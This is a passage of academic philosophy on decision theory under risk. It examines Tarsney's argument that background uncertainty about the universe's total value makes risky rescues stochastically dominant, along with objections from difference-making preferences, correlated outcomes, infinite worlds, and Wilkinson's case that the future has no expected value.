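Tarsney also tries to model the background. The total depends on how many galaxies there are, how many beings live in each, and how well they fare. Cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, and one estimate he cites makes it at least 7.7 times larger than the part we can observe. He borrows a prior on which, if the universe is finite, every value of a curvature parameter between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Less curvature means a larger universe, and the resulting probability density for a volume V is proportional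 to V^(−5/3). Making a volume eight times larger makes the universe only four times less likely to exceed it, so the tail is far heavier than exponential. Observations cannot rule out the far tail, because astronomers measure curvature to about one part in 10,000 and all the universes in that tail are flatter than that.

To infer the universe's value from its size, we have to assume that larger universes don't have far fewer inhabitants per galaxy, and that the average life could be either good or bad. We need the second assumption because the background value would have a sharp lower edge if the average life could only be good.

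His remaining argument, which does not depend on cosmology, is that if we are unsure which distribution is right, we should average the candidates. Far enough from the centre, the average behaves like the candidate with the heaviest tails. Suppose someone is almost certain that the background is normal with a standard deviation of 100 lives, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a Laplace distribution with a scale of 100. Beyond about 630 lives from the centre, most of the probability comes from the Laplace part. The normal density is still changing by only about 6 per cent per life at that distance, so the gamble dominates. It would still dominate if the Laplace distribution had only a one in 10⁴⁰⁰ chance of being right.

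This is hard to reject, since few people would assign zero probability to large tails. But it is odd that a duty to gamble with lives could depend on whether someone's confidence in a hypothesis is zero or 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

### How wide the uncertainty is

Width matters more than tails for most practical purposes, and the evidence about width is better. Tarsney suggests that the middle half of our uncertainty about the total should span at least 10⁹ lives. That seems conservative, because about 100 billion people have been born so far, and if our estimate of how well they fared is off by an average of 1 per cent of a good life, the total error is a billion lives.

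Of the earlier choices, the bold response to an outbreak requires the most background uncertainty, but a Laplace scale of only 1,216 lives is enough. The scale needed grows with the stakes. An even chance of saving a billion people would dominate saving 400 million for certain only if the scale were at least about 1.2 billion, which is more than Tarsney's lower estimate guarantees. Unless our uncertainty is much wider than that estimate, the argument could therefore fail to cover decisions about pandemics or nuclear war, where many people would most want to be cautious.

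People who care about more than total value can use the argument too. Tarsney notes that only extreme moral views would give an ordinary promise a weight anywhere near that of a billion lives, so adding promises to the local payoffs changes little. Someone who cares about only a few people, or only about themselves, has much less background uncertainty.

Pomatto and colleagues give an idea of how much background uncertainty such a person needs. The background that makes their even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 dominate refusing has a standard deviation of about $3,500, and the one for an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 has a standard deviation of $4,551. They consider this much uncertainty plausible for people who might lose their jobs or whose houses might change in value. They also cite evidence that important macroeconomic variables, like the backgrounds they construct,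 are roughly normal around the middle but have heavier tails.

Both figures are sufficient but not necessary. The second gamble is Tarsney's with $50 in place of each life, so a Laplace background with a scale of about $104, or a standard deviation of $147, is enough. A Laplace standard deviation of about $85 is enough for the first gamble. Most adults are more uncertain than that about next year's income.

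### If the tails are thin

If someone rejects all three arguments and has an exactly normal background with a standard deviation of 100 lives, the gamble that saves two people or causes one death falls short of dominance, as we saw, but the failure occurs only more than about 48 standard deviations below the centre. A wider background moves the failure further out but doesn't remove it. With a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, it begins 481 standard deviations below the centre.

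We can see how small the failure is by lining up the possible totals under each option from worst to best, as we did with the numbered balls. The gamble is worse on fewer than one ball in 10⁵⁰⁰, and then by at most one life. Averaged over all the balls, it is better by half a life.

Most cautious rescuers would accept the gamble. Buchak's rescuer, with r(p) = p², gains about 0.49 from it against this background, almost its full expected value. The rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n) still refuses, no matter how wide the normal background is. But with a standard deviation of 100 lives, nearly all of this rescuer's expected disutility comes from totals between 9,700 and 10,300 lives below the centre, so their choice depends almost entirely on events about 100 standard deviations below it.

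Economists have a weaker test, *almost stochastic dominance*, that allows small violations of dominance. Let A be the total amount, summed over all payoff levels, by which the first option is more likely than the second to reach each level, and let V be the total by which it is less likely. The first option almost dominates the second if V/(A + V) is no more than a chosen tolerance, which must be below one half. For the gamble without any background uncertainty, A is 1 and V is 0.5, so the ratio is one third. With the normal background, it is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

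The test limits how risk-averse someone can be. If the steepest part of a utility function has slope M and the shallowest has slope m, the first option's advantage in expected utility is at least mA − MV, so everyone whose M/m is below A/V must prefer it. Against the normal background, this includes everyone whose M/m is below 10⁵⁰⁰. Even without a background, saving 1,000 people with probability 0.5 almost dominates saving ten with probability 0.51, at a tolerance of about 0.0002.

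The limit on slopes is a new premise about how much risk to take, and nothing in the case for ordinary dominance supports it, although it seems to give the obvious judgements easily and without any claims about the universe. It would also mean that we again have to take the long shots that Tarsney wanted to make optional. If we compare a 10⁻²² chance of saving 10⁵² people with saving one for certain, A is about 10³⁰ and V is about 1, so the long shot almost dominates at any tolerance above 10⁻³⁰.

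If we tolerated small *probabilities* of being behind, we would treat the two cases differently. The long shot is behind on nearly every ball when lined up without a background, while the gamble against a normal background is behind on almost none. It is therefore sensible to disregard a failure 48 standard deviations out. This tolerance is less suitable as a general rule, because the small losses it permits could add up over a series of choices.

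### Methuselah's box

The normative question is whether uncertainty about distant beings should affect a choice that makes no difference to them. Tarsney admits that the idea that it should seems counterintuitive, and uses a simpler case to try to make sense of it.

In a hypothetical case, Methuselah knows he is the only being who will ever exist. He makes just one choice, between 100 years of happy life for certain and a gamble with a 0.1 chance of 1,500 happy years and a 0.9 chance of none. The expected values are 100 and 150 years, but Tarsney thinks Methuselah may rationally choose either. He won't face the gamble repeatedly, so its results can't average out over the long run, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't determine how much risk he should accept.

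Now add a box. After Methuselah has chosen, it draws a number from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000 and adds that many years to his life, happy ones if the number is positive and unhappy ones if it is negative. He lives only the net total. The gamble now stochastically dominates. (With a Laplace box, a scale of about 1,600 years would be enough.)

Methuselah's reason for playing safe was that it guaranteed him at least 100 happy years. With the box, neither option guarantees him any minimum. His chance of at least 100 years is 0.5 if he plays safe and about 0.5016 if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total he might care about. Tarsney concludes that he now ought to gamble.

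He then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian who can add 100 happy years to the world for certain or take a 0.1 chance of adding 1,500. Her uncertainty about everyone else's welfare has the same distribution as the box. Since Alice does not care whose years they are, her choice has the same structure as Methuselah's. His last example is Bob, who has many kinds of moral reason, some unrelated to welfare. If these reasons combine into a single measure of how worthwhile an action is, and Bob's uncertainty about that measure has the same shape, the same comparison applies to him.

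The case is persuasive about Methuselah, but the step to Alice is open to question. Methuselah experiences the total himself, so if the box gives a bad number, every year he gains from his choice belongs to a life that is going badly. Nobody experiences Alice's total, and the people she helps are no worse off if a distant galaxy turns out to be full of misery. Alice can reply that she is choosing for the sake of the whole, and that a utilitarian can care about a total that nobody experiences. That is a good reply for utilitarians, but a rescuer who thinks about the people in the water one by one may not accept it.

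Methuselah must choose before the box opens, and Tarsney's rule requires him to gamble. If he could look first, the rule would again let him take the certain 100 years, whatever number he saw, and he knows this when he chooses. The requirement to gamble therefore comes from his ignorance and not from anything he might learn. This is less troubling than the reversal that Buchak's rescuer faces over the Indus Valley, because the rule never requires Methuselah to change his mind after looking.

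### Caring about the difference one makes

A rescuer might care about the difference their own action makes rather than the total. The distant population is the same whether or not they act, so it cancels when we subtract what would have happened anyway. The certain rescue then saves one life and the gamble saves three or none, so neither dominates the other.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that the desire to make a difference cannot be pure benevolence, which they understand as preferring one thing to another exactly when it is better. In the strongest version of the view they oppose, this desire concerns the difference between the outcome if one acts and the outcome if one does nothing. It isn't a wish to be the one who jumps in to save a drowning person, since that would justify pushing ahead of a stronger swimmer.

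Even so, the preference can be strange. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who always wants to make a bigger difference should hope that the landslide is severe. Jon does not control the landslide, so this hope cannot lead him to act badly, but caution about the difference he makes can.

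One of their examples, with numbers filled in and read as lives, is a choice that depends on a coin toss:

| Option | Survivors on heads | Survivors on tails | Difference made on heads | Difference made on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Option A is certain to save ten people, while option B has an even chance of saving 21 or none. A rescuer who is cautious about the difference they make can prefer A. With square-root utility, for example, A has an expected utility of 3.16 and B has 2.29. But if ten other people survive exactly when B would save no one, the total number of survivors is equally likely to be 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 21 under B, so B stochastically dominates A in total survivors.

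Unlike Tarsney's background, the background here is correlated with how B turns out, because B saves people exactly when everyone would otherwise have died. The example therefore needs only one coin flip, with no claims about the tails of a distribution or the size of the universe. If there is also a wide independent background, a rescuer who saves one person for certain rather than gambling on saving three also chooses a dominated option, measured by total survivors.

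Greaves and colleagues add a problem for groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose either a safe project, which saves two people but does harm equal to, say, a tenth of a life, or a risky project, which saves four people or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed. If both are cautious about their own contribution, they both play safe, for a total worth 3.8 lives, even though they would save four people for certain if they both took the risk.

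Many donors split their gifts between charities, or prefer global health to work on extinction risk, because they don't want to risk their money achieving nothing. Greaves and colleagues point out that risk aversion supports these choices only if donors are averse to risk in their own impact. Aversion to risk in how well the world goes might even favour reducing extinction risk.

They do not claim that difference-making preferences are always wrong, since morality may include more than benevolence. They consider that people might want their lives to be meaningful, and might feel that a sacrifice that achieves nothing was in vain. They answer that if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, it is odd to find it in a preference that works against the good. This seems right for a donor who sets out to do as much good as possible, but it has less force against a rescuer who never claimed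 to be promoting the total good.

Such a rescuer might say that only what happens to these four people matters, not the rescuer's own impact or the universe. The background then consists only of the chance that some of the four would survive anyway. It is bounded at zero and four, so it cannot make the gamble dominate, as Tarsney's argument requires. However, a rescuer who cares about each of the four has a strong reason to accept *ex ante* Pareto, which makes the equal-chances argument harder to reject. That argument favours the gamble as long as it doesn't matter which of the four survive.

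### When the parts do not separate

Tarsney also assumes that local and background payoffs can be added together. This requires that when two outcomes share one part, we can rank them by the other part alone. Total utilitarianism implies this condition. The condition fails if we should maximise *average* welfare, because how much a life adds to the average depends on how many other people there are and how well they fare. It also fails if we think it especially important that humanity survives. Saving at least one of four people would then matter much more if they might be the last people alive, so we could not assign the rescue a payoff without knowing about the rest of the world.

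The assumption that the gamble is statistically independent of the background can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose the gamble is giving a drug that saves two people if it works and kills one if it doesn't, and doctors elsewhere are already using the same drug. If it works, the rest of the world is better too. With Tarsney's Laplace background, whose scale is about 167 lives, giving the drug no longer stochastically dominates withholding it if the rest of the world is more than about 114 lives better when the drug works than when it fails. This is because the bad result tends to come when the total is already low, which makes very low totals more likely.

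We can often deal with this correlation by treating the correlated part separately and relying on the remaining uncertainty. This works as long as the correlated part is smaller than roughly 0.69 times the scale of the remaining background. If that scale is a billion lives, the drug's success elsewhere would have to be worth about 690 million lives for the result to fail. Uncertainty about which beings are conscious is harder to handle, because the answer could change the value of both a local project and nearly everything else.

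Tarsney also assumes that people have precise probabilities, which may seem absurd for the population of the universe, but the argument does not need much precision. If someone considers a range of distributions and the gamble dominates under each of them, it does not matter which is correct. The range cannot, however, include distributions so narrow that the gamble fails to dominate.

An infinite universe is a more serious difficulty, and Tarsney does not claim to solve it. If there are infinitely many good lives elsewhere, adding one more does not raise the total. We could treat all infinitely good worlds as ties and compare options only by what they would achieve if the universe is finite. The gamble would still dominate, since any chance that the universe is finite would be enough to give it the advantage. But then saving a life in an infinite universe would achieve nothing. We need some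 way of comparing infinite worlds, such as the growing-spheres principle from the long-run arguments, and how much of Tarsney's result survives depends on which one we choose.

His defence is that infinite payoffs cause more problems for expected value than for dominance. Suppose one option has a 0.01 chance of an infinitely good outcome, another has a 0.1 chance, and each otherwise yields 10. Both expected values are infinite, so they give no reason to prefer the second option, but dominance requires preferring it. If an infinitely bad outcome is also possible, expected value is undefined, but dominance can still rank the options when one has both a higher chance of the good outcome and a lower chance of the bad one.

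### A future without an expected value

Expected values can be undefined even if every possible total is finite. In the *Pasadena game*, a relative of the St. Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. If it first does so on toss n, you win 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and lose 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The expected value should be 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, but we can get any sum we like by reordering the terms. For a similar reason, the Cauchy distribution has no expected value, so neither of Methuselah's options has one once the box is there.

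Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the value of the real future has no expectation. One argument is that this follows if there is any chance at all that somebody will someday play a Pasadena game for moral stakes. Wilkinson does not rely much on this argument, since we might reasonably claim to know that nobody ever will.

The better argument uses a model of how life might spread. Imagine clusters of civilisation so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach another. Each cluster may found new ones or die out, and founding is at least as likely as dying. The average year in a cluster may turn out good or bad. Wilkinson simplifies the resulting distribution to the *Aquila game*, whose density at a total value of v is

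p(v) = a/(b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. The chance of a total above v shrinks in proportion to 1/√v, so if we quadruple v, the chance only halves. Good futures therefore contribute an infinite amount to the expectation and bad ones an infinite negative amount, and the sum is undefined. Mixing the game with more modest predictions doesn't help, because any positive probability of it leaves the total without an expectation.

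The expectation would exist if we were certain that the future's value could not exceed some limit in either direction, even 10¹⁰⁰ lives. We might argue that there must be such a limit because nothing can grow for ever. Wilkinson replies that we do not know that such growth is impossible, and that the model never implies infinite survival. This resembles Tarsney's argument from mixtures, where any confidence in a large-tailed distribution was enough to give the mixture large tails. The cosmological prior used in that discussion has the same consequence, since it gives the universe an infinite expected size. Someone who accepts those arguments for large tails will find it hard to insist that the total has an expected value.

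This is awkward for anyone who ranks options by the expected total. Wilkinson notes that such a person could not say whether Frosties are better than Sugar Puffs for breakfast, or even that the two are equally good, because each choice leads to a future with no expected value. They also could not say that saving a child is better than doing nothing.

Dominance works much better here. Adding one life to every possible total raises the chance of reaching each level, so saving the child dominates. The Aquila game also has large tails in Tarsney's sense. With this game as the background, the gamble on saving three people dominates saving one for certain whenever b is above about 2.1, even though neither total has an expected value.

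A defender of expected value can recover these verdicts by averaging differences. In Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory*, we line up each option's outcomes from worst to best and average the gaps between the two options. If the options have a limited range of local payoffs and the same independent background, this average equals the difference in their expected local values, which is half a life for the original rescues. So we can still maximise expected value in ordinary choices when the totals are undefined, provided that we apply it to differences.

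The method fails when a choice alters the probability of the troublesome future itself, for instance by reducing the risk of extinction. Wilkinson therefore proposes *Invariant Value Theory*. We line up the two options as before, cut off the same small fraction ε at each end, average what is left, and see what happens as ε shrinks to zero. If v_A(P) is the value a fraction P of the way up option A's distribution, the comparison depends on

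lim_{ε→0} ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP,

and A is at least as good as B if the limit is zero or more. The theory agrees with expected value wherever expected value is defined, and it gives the symmetrical Aquila game a value of zero.

If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the theory also implies that even the slightest increase in the probability of long-term survival is better than any finite benefit now. Wilkinson thinks other faithful extensions of expected value will probably have the same implication. Dominance does not, because a higher chance of survival means a higher chance of both a very good future and a very bad one, so neither option dominates. The same applies to Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, which we assumed would all be good. If there is even a small chance that they would be miserable, no reduction in extinction risk dominates saving one person.

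An expected-utility maximiser could avoid undefined expectations by adopting a utility function that flattens out for very good and very bad totals, as any bounded function does. Wilkinson regards this as a surprising argument for sensitivity to risk, but notes that the maximiser would be choosing an attitude to risk merely to keep expectations defined. Invariant Value Theory stays risk-neutral but violates von Neumann–Morgenstern independence. Wilkinson accepts this partly because earlier results show that any theory that satisfies independence here must violate some other very plausible condition. If the future is like the Aquila game, people who want to extend expected value to choices about human survival may have to give up an axiom that many of them took to be its foundation.
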